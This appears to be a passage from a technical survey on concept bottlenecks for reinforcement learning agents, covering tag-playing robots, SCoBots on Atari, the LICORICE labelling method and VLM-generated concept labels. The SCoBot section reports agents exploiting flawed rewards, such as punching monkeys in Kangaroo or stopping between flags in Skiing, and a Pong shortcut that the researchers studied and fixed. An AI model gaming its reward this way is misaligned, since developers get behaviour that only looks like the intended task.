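- Position: the distance to each attacker

"Target" differs from the other concepts because it contains an expert's advice. Its true value is the attacker that is nearest at the start, and it stays the same until somebody tags that attacker. This rule stops a defender from switching between two attackers at similar distances. An agent that learns to predict Target therefore learns a tactic, so its advantage over an agent without concepts could come partly from the expert's advice. But the advice mattered little here. With two robots on each side, a model trained only on Orientation and Position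 won 80% of its simulated games, compared with 83% for a model trained on all five concepts.

Zabounidis and colleagues compared a design with no concepts, a true bottleneck, and a design in which unnamed units passed extra information to the action head. The last design had only the first three concepts, and training kept its unnamed units uncorrelated with them. The table gives the share of games the defenders won. "Corrected" means a program replaced wrong concept estimates with the true values at every step.

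| Game | No concepts | Bottleneck | Bottleneck, corrected | Unnamed units added | Unnamed units added, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| Simulated, 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| Simulated, 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| Physical, 2 against 2 | 35% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

In simulation, the model with the concept bottleneck does far better than the one without it. Most bottlenecks in earlier sections lowered accuracy somewhat, but this one helped because the expert picked concepts that contain nearly everything a defender needs. The model without concepts had to learn the same quantities from reward alone, and it ended up driving in circles while constantly trying to tag, whatever the attackers did.

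The researchers also report that concepts make learning more stable and reduce the experience it requires. They support this with training curves from five runs of the two-against-two game, but don't state how many steps the concepts save. The comparison is uneven because the concept models received true concept values throughout ten million training steps, while the other model received only reward. They set λ to 10, a value that had stopped most of Grupen's agents from learning anything. A value of λ means little outside its own task, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards and on how many concepts L_C adds up.

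Four small wheeled robots played the physical games on a square about 1.8 metres wide, using policies trained in simulation with no further training. The real robots accelerated and turned differently from the simulated ones, and the bottleneck's win rate fell from 83% to 25%. The circling robots did slightly better, at 35%, because their behaviour had never depended on the opponents. The two physical win rates come from 20 games each, so they differ by two wins.

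The predicted concept values make it possible to locate the failure. The estimated angle to an opponent was typically off by about 18 degrees in simulation but about 107 degrees on the physical robots, roughly the error of a program that always answers "straight ahead" when opponents stand in random directions. The "Target" concept was wrong 92% of the time. With the concept values corrected, the same action head won 19 games out of 20, so the fault lay in the concept predictor, g, and an engineer could retrain g alone and keep the head.

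The result is weaker evidence that a person could correct a robot's mistakes while it is operating. The bottleneck had 13 concept units for each defender, too many for a person to check and correct at every step of a moving game. A program made the corrections instead, using positions from a motion-capture system that tracked all four robots. Angles and distances can be calculated from those positions with simple geometry, so the program could have replaced the learned predictor altogether. On a car, the nearest equivalent would be a second sensor, such as a radar that measures the distance ahead, overriding a camera's estimate.

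The agents won 80% of the physical games when only Orientation and Position were corrected, but 60% when Range and Target were corrected as well and Strategy was not. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that the two extra corrections made the estimates of Strategy worse. The difference is four games out of 20 and might be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that each additional correction helps. When the policy included unnamed units, correction didn't help at all, possibly because those units carried errors from the change of surroundings that nobody could overwrite.

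The expert wrote a function that computes the labels from the game's state. This was easy for angles, but it was possible for Strategy only because the researchers' program had chosen the attackers' strategy. On a road, nobody knows another driver's plan at the time, and a recording shows only what the driver eventually did.

### From objects to relations to a decision tree

Grupen's agents and the tag players learn to estimate concepts, and an ordinary neural network turns those estimates into actions. A person can read the estimates but can't easily follow how the network turns them into actions. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues made both steps readable in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) with Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, which play Atari video games.

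A SCoBot works in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, position, previous position, size and colour. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations from that list, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of a single object. The third is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In the game Skiing, one path through the tree ends in steering right because the signed distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

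A decision tree has no weights, so it can't be trained directly on reward through small weight adjustments. Delfosse and colleagues therefore train a small neural network on the relations first, then fit a tree that reproduces its choices. They don't need a concept loss or a λ, because the object list comes ready-made and the relations are plain formulas. Training also can't push hidden information into the concept values. A SCoBot learns its controller from concepts it is given, while the 2015 driving system learned its concepts and used a hand-written controller.

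The relations matter because each test in a tree compares one number with one threshold. Whether the ball is above the paddle depends on two numbers. The tree can check this with one test if it receives their difference, but otherwise it needs many tests to approximate the comparison. When the researchers removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while the neural networks did clearly worse in only one.

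Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots score at least as well as standard deep agents in all nine games. However, the deep agents learned from pixels, while the SCoBots were given a nearly perfect list of objects. The deep agents' scores also vary greatly with the version of the game. In Kangaroo, they averaged 790 points in the version used for the comparison and 13,297 in an older one. SCoBots averaged about 4,050 in the newer version, with some human guidance. I think the result shows that readable policies can play these games competently.

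### An agent that followed the wrong paddle

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. Trained agents win easily. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a SCoBot that played Pong and found that it largely ignored the ball and moved its paddle according to the vertical distance between the two paddles.

The strategy works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a short delay. In a sample of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

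To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of the deep agents, which had learned the same shortcut. Heat maps of the deep agents' decisions had not revealed the fault, because they marked both paddles and the ball as important, as one would expect of an agent playing Pong sensibly.

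Hiding the opponent would have exposed the deep agents' fault without a concept layer, but there was no obvious reason to try it while the agents were winning. The tree provided one, much as the low cyclist reading gave Motional's engineers a reason to examine a car that kept stopping safely. The Pong evidence is stronger than the Motional evidence because the tree shows the exact comparison behind each move, and the follow-up experiment tested that comparison directly.

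Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new agent could use only the ball and its own paddle, and it played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden. Its average score in the normal game was 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the original agent.

A car could learn a similar shortcut. The vehicle ahead usually stops at a red light, so a policy might brake for that vehicle and never learn to respond to the light. The Pong repair wouldn't work here, because a Pong agent can play well without seeing its opponent, but a car needs to see the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it. Developers would instead need training cases in which the light and the vehicle ahead call for different actions, such as when the driver ahead runs a red light.

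Other faults came from the reward, and the named relations made new rewards easy to write. In Kangaroo, the player should climb to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. With an added reward for moving towards the baby, the agents completed the level. In Skiing, the first added reward was readable but still had an unintended best strategy. It was based on the agent's position relative to the two flags of a gate, and the agent learned to stop between them. After the researchers added a reward for speed, the agent's average score rose to about 83% of the way from random play to human play.

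The object lists came from OCAtari, a tool that reads positions from the game's memory. A car must instead rely on a perception system, which makes mistakes. Delfosse and colleagues imitated such mistakes by dropping 5% of detections and shifting positions by a few pixels, and performance fell noticeably only in Kangaroo. However, they ran this test with neural networks instead of the decision trees, and random misses are milder than those in traffic, where a parked van can hide a child for several seconds. Object lists also fit some scenes badly. The researchers say their concepts don't yet cover the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, and the layout of a road junction raises the same difficulty.

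### Newer agents and physical arms

An agent can also form its own concepts, which removes the need for labels but leaves the concepts without names. *Prism* (2026) trains agents that play the board game Go through a layer of numbered concepts, with no measurable loss in performance. One concept, C16, was active in 15.4% of positions. When the experimenters replaced the agent's moves in those positions with random legal ones, its win rate against a standard Go program fell from 100% to 51.8%. Doing the same for the most common concept, active in 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by only about nine percentage points. A concept's frequency is evidently a poor guide to its importance. But knowing that C16 is active is of little use to a supervisor until somebody works out what those positions have in common.

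*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses among named, human-readable concepts according to how much they matter for decisions. This could help developers who can't afford to label everything. Ye and colleagues point out that joint training needs labels for every state the agent encounters, often millions.

Work on physical robots has turned to arms that handle objects, as in *ConceptTree* (2026). In *CDE* (2025), a Franka robot arm was trained by reward in simulation, with a vision-language model supplying the concepts. The arm lifted its object in 8 of 10 real attempts, but ten attempts are too few to establish how reliable the policy is. Its wrist camera makes the set-up closer to a car's than that of the tag robots, which depended on a room with motion-capture equipment.

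## How many labels a policy needs, and how to learn from few

Software can label some concepts at almost no cost, but people have to label the rest. Human labeling is especially expensive in reinforcement learning, because the agent visits millions of states. In five games and grid worlds, Ye and colleagues used a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen labels instead of millions, but those labels were almost free of errors.

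### Where labels come from

| Source | What it can supply | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Any property the program keeps track of, such as "door open" | Anything the programmers did not model |
| Game memory | Positions of objects, with small errors | Goals and plans |
| Maps | Lanes, crossings, speed limits | Anything that moves |
| Tracks of road users | Distances, speeds, who is ahead of whom | Gestures, glances, intentions |
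| A robot's joint and gripper signals | When a movement starts and ends | What the movement was for |
| Human annotators | Anything people can see and agree on | Exact speeds and angles |

For real traffic, the nuPlan benchmark shows how much software can label. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities with 73 types of automatic scenario tag. A perception program first locates and follows every road user. It runs after the drive, so it can use later frames as well as earlier ones. The researchers then combine these tracks with a human-annotated map and write each tag as a database query. Three of the definitions are:

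- "near multiple vehicles": more than six moving vehicles within 8 metres, while the car drives faster than 6 metres a second
- "behind long vehicle": a vehicle over 8 metres long is 3 to 10 metres ahead in the same lane
- "waiting for pedestrian to cross": a pedestrian near a crosswalk is within 8 metres and 1.5 seconds, the car is not stopped, and the pedestrian is not at a pick-up zone

Kenny and colleagues used similar definitions for their concepts, such as "close to another vehicle", which means within 3 metres. They chose Motional's experimental car partly because its data sets already had such annotations.

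Tags like these take little work to produce, but they make imperfect concept labels. Karnchanachari and colleagues checked 100 examples of each tag by hand and refined or dropped queries that returned too many wrong ones. They cared less about missed examples because they wanted the tags for finding test scenarios. A concept predictor also has to learn when a concept is false, and a missing tag is poor evidence that it is. For example, the tag "waiting for pedestrian to cross" no longer applies once the car has stopped completely, even if the car is still waiting for the pedestrian.

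The labelling program infers the colour of traffic lights from the traffic. It labels a light green if vehicles are crossing the junction, red if they are braking or standing in the lane before it, and "unknown" if it observes no traffic in the lane. On about 1,000 hand-labelled frames, it was right 68.7% of the time, slightly better than a camera-based detector at 66.4%. A network trained on these labels to recognise a "red light" concept could score well by detecting stopped cars. The policy would then have the kind of shortcut that a concept layer is supposed to expose, but the shortcut would be labelled "red light".

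The tracks are also less reliable for the road users most at risk. The detector's F1 score was 0.86 for ordinary cars but 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.73 for cyclists. The researchers left out night driving and heavy rain because they would have made the tracks worse, so the data has no labels for the conditions in which a supervisor might most want an explanation.

No automatic source provides labels for some useful driving concepts, such as whether a pedestrian has noticed the car, whether another driver is waving it through, or whether a police officer is directing traffic. Software can check later whether the pedestrian crossed, but that doesn't establish whether they looked ready to cross. A household robot might need to know whether a cup is clean, a lid is screwed on tightly, or somebody is still using the knife on the table. A simulator can supply these labels only if its programmers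 built the concepts in, and the gripper's signals can show that the hand closed but not whether the cup is clean.

### What people charge for labels

Labelling video takes much less work when annotators mark the start and end of an event instead of judging every frame. At ten frames a second, a concept that stays true for eight seconds takes two marks instead of 80 labels. *RoboAtom* (2026) estimates that human annotation of robot video costs about 100 dollars per hour of footage. A model proposed the segments, and annotators corrected the boundaries and descriptions. For *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), annotators marked the moments when a robot retried a failed movement. No annotator needed more than 30 minutes for 30 recordings, and their marks differed by 0.19 seconds on average. These figures cover only retries, and the researchers excluded several messier kinds of error, such as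 collisions and grasping the wrong object.

*ConceptTree* reduces labeling by obtaining labels for the first frame of every 50 and copying them to the other 49, although some of the copied labels will be wrong. This suits a robot arm in the middle of one movement. But on a road, 50 frames at ten frames a second last five seconds, long enough for a cyclist to enter and leave the scene.

### Why reinforcement learning multiplies the need

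With recorded data, a developer knows in advance which states need labels, but joint training on reward needs labels for every state the agent visits. Ye and colleagues trained single-agent versions of Concept Policy Models, the design from the game of tag, using between 1 million and 15 million labelled states.

In DoorKey, where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square, the Concept Policy Model used 4 million labelled states. At ten seconds per state, a person would need about 11,100 hours to label them, or more than five years of full-time work. Labelling 300 states would take 50 minutes.

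Using all the labels at the start of training works badly. When Ye and colleagues labelled only the first 300 states that the agent visited in DoorKey, the final agent earned 46% of the achievable reward and got 46% of the concept values wrong.

### LICORICE step by step

LICORICE, the method of Ye and colleagues, spreads the label budget over several rounds and chooses which states to label in each. In DoorKey, it divides 300 labelled states into two rounds of 150. Each round works as follows:

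1. The agent acts according to its current policy. The program keeps each visited state with probability 0.1 until it has 1,500 candidates, which takes about 15,000 steps.
2. The program trains five separate concept predictors from scratch on all the states labelled so far.
3. It finds the 20 candidates on which the five predictors disagree most and requests their labels. It then repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used the round's 150 labels.
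4. It trains the main concept predictor, g, on all the labelled states, holding some back to decide when to stop.
5. It freezes g and trains the action head, f, on reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The improved policy collects the candidates for the next round.

Random acceptance in step 1 matters because consecutive states are nearly identical. An agent that turns on the spot for four steps produces four images with the same key, door and walls. Keeping one state in ten leaves an average gap of ten steps between candidates. For a task of balancing a pole on a cart, Ye and colleagues kept only one in fifty.

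Freezing g in step 5 stops reward from distorting the concept estimates, so the developer doesn't have to find a suitable λ. But f keeps training after the last labels arrive, and it may lead the agent into states unlike any that g has learned from.

In Boxing and Pong, Ye and colleagues limited this drift. They trained a second action head from scratch at the end, because the first could get stuck in habits from early training. The loss was

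L = L_PPO + β × KL(old policy, new policy),

where the KL term measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and β was 0.01. The penalty keeps the new agent in roughly the same states as the old one, where the labels still apply.

### Choosing states by disagreement

For a concept with separate categories, such as the column of the grid that contains the key, the score of a state s is

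α(s) = 1 − max_c (1/N) Σᵢ [gᵢ(s) = c].

Here N is the number of predictors, gᵢ(s) is the answer of predictor i, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is c and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of predictors that did not give the most common answer. With five predictors, three candidate states might look like this:

| State | Predicted column of the key | Share of the most common answer | α |
|---|---|---|---|
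| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.4 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.6 |

LICORICE would label C first, then B. It would leave A unlabelled, even if the key is in column 2 and all five predictors are wrong. Predictors trained on the same few states can easily share a mistake, so looking for disagreement finds only some of the errors.

For a concept with continuous values, the score is the variance of the predictions:

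α(s) = 1/(N − 1) × Σᵢ (gᵢ(s) − μ(s))²,

where μ(s) is their mean. If the five predictions of the cart's position are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the mean is 0.2 and the variance 0.005. If they are −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the mean is still 0.2, but the variance is 0.325, so the program would ask about the second state. The variance depends on the unit of measurement. The pole's angle always lies between −0.21 and 0.21 radians, so its variance can never exceed about 0.05. Without rescaling, concepts with a wider range would dominate the choice.

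Ye and colleagues also tried an entropy score, which uses the whole spread of answers and averages over the concepts. It worked about as well as the simpler score in DynamicObstacles, a small grid with two moving balls to avoid.

### Millions of labels replaced by thousands

The label budgets count states, so the 300 labelled states in DoorKey contain 3,600 concept values.

| Environment | Concepts per state | Labelled states, LICORICE | Labelled states, Concept Policy Model |
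|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 500 | 4 million |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 4 million |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 1 million |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million |

Ye and colleagues compared LICORICE with three simpler ways to use the same labelling budget: labelling the first states visited, labelling random states, and using the ensemble to pick states at the start of training. The next table gives the average reward over five runs, as a percentage of the reward earned by an agent trained on the true concept values.

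| Environment | First states | Random states | Ensemble, at the start only | LICORICE | Concept Policy Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 23 | 34 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| DoorKey | 46 | 89 | 76 | 99 | 100 |
| DynamicObstacles | 79 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Boxing | 87 | 96 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Pong | 98 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

LICORICE matches the reward of the Concept Policy Models with 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labelled states. Its advantage over the three other low-label methods is large in PixelCartPole, moderate in DoorKey and small elsewhere. Those three methods share the weakness of using up their labels early in training. In PixelCartPole, the random method labels one state in fifty, so it uses all 500 labels in roughly the first 25,000 of 4 million steps.

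Performance also depends steeply on the number of labelled states. In PixelCartPole, LICORICE reached 28% of the achievable reward with 300 labelled states, 77% with 400 and 100% with 500. A developer who stopped at 300 might wrongly conclude that the concepts were unsuitable for the task.

In Pong, reward is a poor guide to how many labels are enough. With 1,000 labelled states, the agent earned 99% of the achievable reward, but g got 65% of the concept values wrong. With 5,000, the reward was about the same and the error fell to 24%. Many of the wrong values were probably close to the truth, because a Pong concept can take hundreds of values and only an exact match counted as correct, whereas in Boxing a position within five pixels counted. An agent needs only 1,000 labels to play well, but at least 5,000 for the concepts it displays to be mostly right.

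### Which parts of the method matter

Ye and colleagues removed one part of LICORICE at a time. The table again gives the percentage of achievable reward.

| Environment | One round only | No random acceptance | No choice by ensemble | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 53 | 97 | 91 | 100 |
| DoorKey | 99 | 78 | 82 | 99 |
| DynamicObstacles | 100 | 98 | 58 | 99 |
| Boxing | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

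In PixelCartPole, spreading the labels over several rounds matters most. Even without the ensemble, labels spread over four rounds gave 91%, compared with 34% for random labels collected early. This is probably because an agent early in training drops the pole at once and sees mostly falling poles, while a good agent has to distinguish small tilts of a nearly upright pole.

Random acceptance matters most in DoorKey, where it made the labelled states more varied. The average distance from each state's concept values to those of its ten nearest neighbours rose from 0.25 to 1.12. In DynamicObstacles, random acceptance made no clear difference, because the balls keep moving and neighbouring states already differ.

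The 58% in DynamicObstacles may be weaker evidence for the ensemble than Ye and colleagues take it to be. The concept error of that version was also zero to two decimal places, so poor concepts can hardly explain the lost reward. The standard deviation over the five runs was 53 percentage points, about what three successful runs and two complete failures would give. An agent in this game can avoid all penalties by standing still, and two of the agents may have learned to do that. More runs would show whether choosing states by ensemble helps here.

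### Correcting the concepts by hand

The researchers also tested whether correcting concept estimates improves a LICORICE agent's actions. They first made the estimates worse by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in PixelCartPole and, in three environments with discrete concepts, changing each value at random with probability 0.2. The reward fell sharply. They then replaced the concepts one at a time with their true values, starting with the one that helped most, and the reward rose again.

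The action head therefore uses the concepts, but the test is easier than real supervision. The noise in PixelCartPole is about as large as the pole's permitted tilt, so removing it was bound to help. Random errors also change from one step to the next, while a real predictor tends to repeat the same mistake in similar scenes. And the researchers ranked the concepts by measuring how much each correction improved the reward, which a supervisor in a moving car could not do.

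### What the label budgets leave out

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE only in games and grid worlds. DoorKey's grid has 16 open cells, and its concepts describe nearly everything in the picture. A street contains far more that matters, and a rare hazard may never appear among the candidate states for labeling. For example, if no child runs into the road while the program is collecting states, the ensemble can't select such a state to be labeled.

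LICORICE reduces the number of labels but not the amount of trial and error. The DoorKey agent took 4 million steps. A car making ten decisions a second would need 111 hours of driving to take that many steps, and much of the driving would be bad, so training would have to happen in a simulator. The simulator could supply many of the labels automatically. LICORICE would be most useful for concepts that are visible in a realistic simulator but that its programmers did not define, such as "pedestrian looks distracted".

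In the main experiments, a program labelled the concepts by reading their values from the environment's source code or the game's memory. Only the values from memory contained small errors. A person could label a DoorKey state in ten seconds, but the concepts in Pong include the paddle's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes), which can take 704 values and which nobody could read from a few frames. When Ye and colleagues used labels from the language model GPT-4o instead, the reward fell in all five environments.

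Tuning also uses labels. The researchers chose the number of rounds for each budget by comparing finished agents, including their concept errors. Their labels were free, but a developer who tried four settings with 300 new labels each would need 1,200 labels. The annotator also has to be available throughout training. In DoorKey, the 50 minutes of labelling are split into 16 batches during a run that can take up to nine hours.

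Annotators can quickly produce many labels for a continuous recording by marking where "door open" begins and ends, but most of these labels are nearly identical. LICORICE selects scattered single states for labeling, which each take longer to judge but contain more new information. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches for the same amount of annotator time.

### Asking for less, or asking better questions

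LICORICE requests labels for all the concept values of a state, even when g is uncertain about only one of them. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), which studies image classification, requests individual values instead. For photographs of faces with 39 concepts each, 2,340 labels would cover 60 complete photographs. The method instead draws 95 photographs and requests labels for the 2,340 most uncertain of their 3,705 values. In driving, this would mean requesting a label for the half-hidden cyclist but not for the obvious green light.

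Uncertainty alone does not measure how much a concept affects the decision. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) tests a rule that weights a concept's uncertainty by its influence on a predicted reward. In the braking example from the first section, the stopped-vehicle estimate has a weight of 4 and the green-light estimate a weight of 2, so if both were equally uncertain, the rule would give priority to labelling the stopped vehicle.

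An agent can also seek out states worth labelling. *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning* (Li and Silver, 2023) describes simulated robots that learn concepts by asking an expert yes-or-no questions, such as whether a block covers a target. The robot starts with one positive and one negative example of each concept. It then plans actions that lead to doubtful cases, such as placing a block half over the target, and asks about them. It asks unless its ensemble is about 99% sure of the answer. Li and Silver report that their method solved more tasks than six alternatives, with few questions and actions. They too assume an expert who never makes a mistake. A car on a public road could not use this method, because learning a concept such as "close to a cyclist" would require driving close to cyclists.

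Another approach is to label a simpler version of the data. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), people label a small number of simulated scenes, and a small model learns the concept from the exact positions of the objects. "Upright", for example, depends on only a few numbers. The small model then labels a large set of simulated sensor readings, and a second network learns from these to recognise the concept without the positions. The researchers used the learned concepts to plan the movements of a real robot arm. The method suits spatial concepts, but not concepts such as whether a cup is clean, which object positions do not show.

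*RoboMonitor* (2026) addresses a related task for physical robots, recognising which phase of a job a robot is in. With 52 labelled recordings, it identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time, compared with 91.7% for a competing method that used 100. Detecting failures, which are rarer than normal phases, needed the larger set.

In imitation learning, developers limit demands on the expert's time in a similar way. *When and What to Teach* (2026) lists successors to DAgger that request the expert's action only when the learner is likely to go wrong, or within a fixed budget of requests. A developer of a concept-based policy could request concept labels at the same times, since the expert is already looking at the state.

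### Choosing which concepts to label

All these methods start from a fixed list of concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to shorten the list by keeping a concept if removing it would give the same description to states that call for different actions. Without "close to cyclist", for instance, the action head might receive the same input for an empty lane and a lane with a cyclist in it.

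To measure this, the researchers use Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. They compare pairs of states that have the same concept values and find the largest difference in Q for any action. If this largest difference is ε, the best policy that uses only those concepts loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

in expected reward compared with the best policy of any kind. With γ = 0.99 that is 20,000 times ε, so the formula is far too loose to predict performance. It does justify looking for the set of concepts with the smallest ε, which the method does with a standard optimisation program.

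The method beat the simpler selection rules in four of five environments when it could keep only a quarter of the candidate concepts and their values were always correct. It did poorly in Pong. On the bird photographs, it chose 80 of 312 concepts, so annotators would have to supply about a quarter as many values per photograph as for all 312. Its accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of that achieved with the 112 concepts that people had picked by hand.

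The experiments also show that more accurate concepts made training faster, while more concepts raised the reward that the agent could eventually reach. In the pole-balancing task, the normalised reward was at most 38 out of 100 with two concepts, however accurate they were, but reached 77 with three concepts that were 95% accurate. A developer with a small budget therefore can't make up for having too few concepts by labelling them more carefully.

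However, selecting the concepts requires the value of every candidate in a sample of states, and a trained agent to estimate Q. In the control tasks, software computed all the candidates from known positions and speeds. On a real road, someone would first have to label every candidate in the sampled states, including those the method then discards.

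## Having pretrained models label the concepts

Most of the experiments described so far took their labels from a simulator or from people. Several research groups have instead used models pretrained on large collections of pictures and text. These models can label concepts that no simulator records, but the concept predictor also learns their mistakes. They recognise objects fairly well but are less reliable at judging whether a door is open, whether one object is inside another, or whether a car is slowing down, which are the kinds of concepts robots and cars often have to act on.

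### Similarity scores, detections and direct questions

Suppose a kitchen robot needs the concept "bread inside microwave". A developer can get labels for it by computing a similarity score, combining an object detector with a rule, or putting a question to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text.

Label-free CBM, published by Oikarinen and colleagues in 2023, uses similarity scores from CLIP, the model Echterhoff and colleagues used to score their 643 driving sentences. CLIP scores how closely a photograph matches a phrase such as "bread inside microwave", a concept layer learns from the scores, and a linear classifier makes the decision. The method can be applied to any concept that fits into a phrase. However, *ConceptTree* points out that a high similarity does not guarantee that the concept is present. For example, CLIP might return 0.27 for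 a loaf inside the microwave and 0.26 for a loaf beside it (invented numbers), because both pictures contain bread and a microwave. A layer trained on such scores learns to detect the objects but little about their relation. "Open microwave" and "closed microwave" can cause the same problem. Motion is even harder, because a car can look the same in a single photograph whether it is speeding up or slowing down.

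A detector such as Grounding DINO draws a box around any object the user names, and a segmentation model such as SAM2 marks the object's pixels. A programmer writes a rule that turns these outputs into labels, for example that the bread is inside the microwave if its box lies within the microwave's box. Such a rule is easy to read and correct. But it uses only 2D boxes, so a loaf in front of the microwave can also satisfy it, and if the detector misses the bread, the rule labels "inside" as false even when the bread is in the microwave. Each object state usually needs its own rule, and labeling motion requires tracking the object from frame to frame.

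*VLG-CBM* (2024) trains its concept layer on boxes of this kind. To vary the training data, it also crops images to one randomly chosen box and keeps only that box's concept as the target. This suits a concept such as "red beak", but it would harm training on a spatial relation between bread and a microwave, for example, because a crop around the bread can cut out the microwave.

The developer asks a VLM whether the bread is inside the microwave and gets a yes or a no. The model can use clues that no rule mentions, such as a reflection in the glass. But its answer involves no measurement that anyone could check, and it depends on how the developer words the question. *Poutine* (2025), which presents a driving model trained partly on labels from the VLM Qwen2.5-VL, reports that yes-or-no questions produced far better labels for important objects than open questions did.

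A developer can also combine many questions in one request. *ConceptTree* asks about every concept in one image, while *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) asks about one concept in a grid of 25 images. An image that never appears in a grid for a given concept has no label for that concept, which is safer than treating the image as a negative example.

| Source of labels | Typical errors on object states | Typical errors on spatial relations | Typical errors on motion |
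|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | "Open" and "closed" can score alike | "Inside" and "beside" can score alike | A still image hardly shows it |
| Detector and rules | No label without a special rule | Overlap in the picture passes for containment | A missed detection breaks the track |
| Questions to a VLM | Small or hidden details | Exact positions | Speeds and changes of speed, even with several frames |

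### GPT-4o as an annotator in games

In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested a VLM, GPT-4o, as the annotator for LICORICE. It supplied the labels in place of the error-free program, with the same label budgets as before. The researchers also measured its error rate by comparing its labels for samples of 50 observations with the true values.

| Environment | Reward with true labels | Reward with GPT-4o's labels | GPT-4o's error | Trained predictor's error |
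|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 100% | 6% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DoorKey | 99% | 83% | 30% | 31% |
| DynamicObstacles | 99% | 88% | 13% | 13% |
| Boxing | 100% | 22% | 82% | 98% |
| Pong | 100% | 13% | 87% | 73% |

The rewards are percentages of what an agent earns with the true concept values. Each error is the share of concept values that are wrong, except in PixelCartPole, where it is the mean squared error.

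GPT-4o's labels were usable in the two grid worlds but not in the other three environments. In the grid worlds, the trained predictor was wrong about as often as GPT-4o, so training did not correct for its labeling mistakes. More labels did not reliably help. In DoorKey, the concept error fell as the label budget grew, but in some other environments both the error and the reward fluctuated.

Although the DoorKey prompt explained the coordinates and every symbol, GPT-4o gave the wrong column for the agent in 36% of cases and the wrong row in 41%. It was wrong about whether the door was open in 38% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. In DynamicObstacles, which has nine cells and no door or key, it got the agent's position wrong in only 3% to 4% of cases but the agent's direction wrong in 20%.

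The DoorKey agent earned 83% of the achievable reward even though nearly a third of its concept values were wrong, probably because a wrong step in this game often wastes only a little time. It also did much better than the agent that received error-free labels for only the first 300 states, so the choice of which states to label can matter as much as the accuracy of the labels.

In PixelCartPole, GPT-4o's mean squared error was 0.31 for the cart's velocity and 0.63 for the pole's angular velocity. Ye and colleagues attribute these errors to the continuous values and to GPT-4o's lack of knowledge about the game's physical quantities. But the prompt contained only four frames and the last action, without the time between frames, so a person could not have calculated the velocities from it either.

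The mean squared error for the pole's angle was 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 radians. The angle never exceeds 0.21 radians, so an annotator who always answered "upright" might have done as well.

Boxing and Pong required pixel coordinates with 88 to 210 possible values, and Pong also required velocities, acceleration and jerk calculated across frames. GPT-4o got 67% to 99% of these values wrong, depending on the concept. A detector returns coordinates directly, so it would suit such concepts better. A developer can use a different annotator for each concept, such as a detector for positions and a VLM for whether a cup is clean.

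### Yes-or-no labels for a kitchen robot

*ConceptTree*, published in July 2026, used the newer model GPT-5.1 and asked it only yes-or-no questions. The robot is a Franka arm watched by a fixed camera at its side. The arm has skills such as "open fridge" or "pour cola into cup", each with its own trained controller. The concept-based policy decides only which skill comes next.

Training takes five steps:

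1. A language model reads the task, the skills and the order in which an expert uses them. It proposes concepts about whether an object is visible, what state it is in and where it is relative to other objects.
2. The researchers remove candidates that are ambiguous, redundant, irrelevant or invisible to the side camera. This leaves between 11 and 21 concepts for each task.
3. GPT-5.1 answers 1 or 0 for every concept in an image. The prompt tells it to answer 0 if it is uncertain.
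4. A concept layer learns from these labels. A frozen image network turns each picture into 512 numbers. For each concept, the layer computes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a value between 0 and 1.
5. A decision tree learns to choose the expert's skill from those values.

The robot then works without GPT-5.1. The loss for the concept layer is

L = L_concept + λ L_skill,

where L_concept measures the disagreement with GPT-5.1's labels. L_skill measures how badly a simple linear classifier predicts the expert's skill from the concept values.

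Five demonstrations of each of four tasks produced 9,000 frames, and GPT-5.1 labelled one in 50, or 180 images. With the final concept lists, these images required 2,935 values, which a person could supply in about 49 minutes at one second each. The experiment therefore tests whether such labels are good enough. The saving in labour would come with larger data sets.

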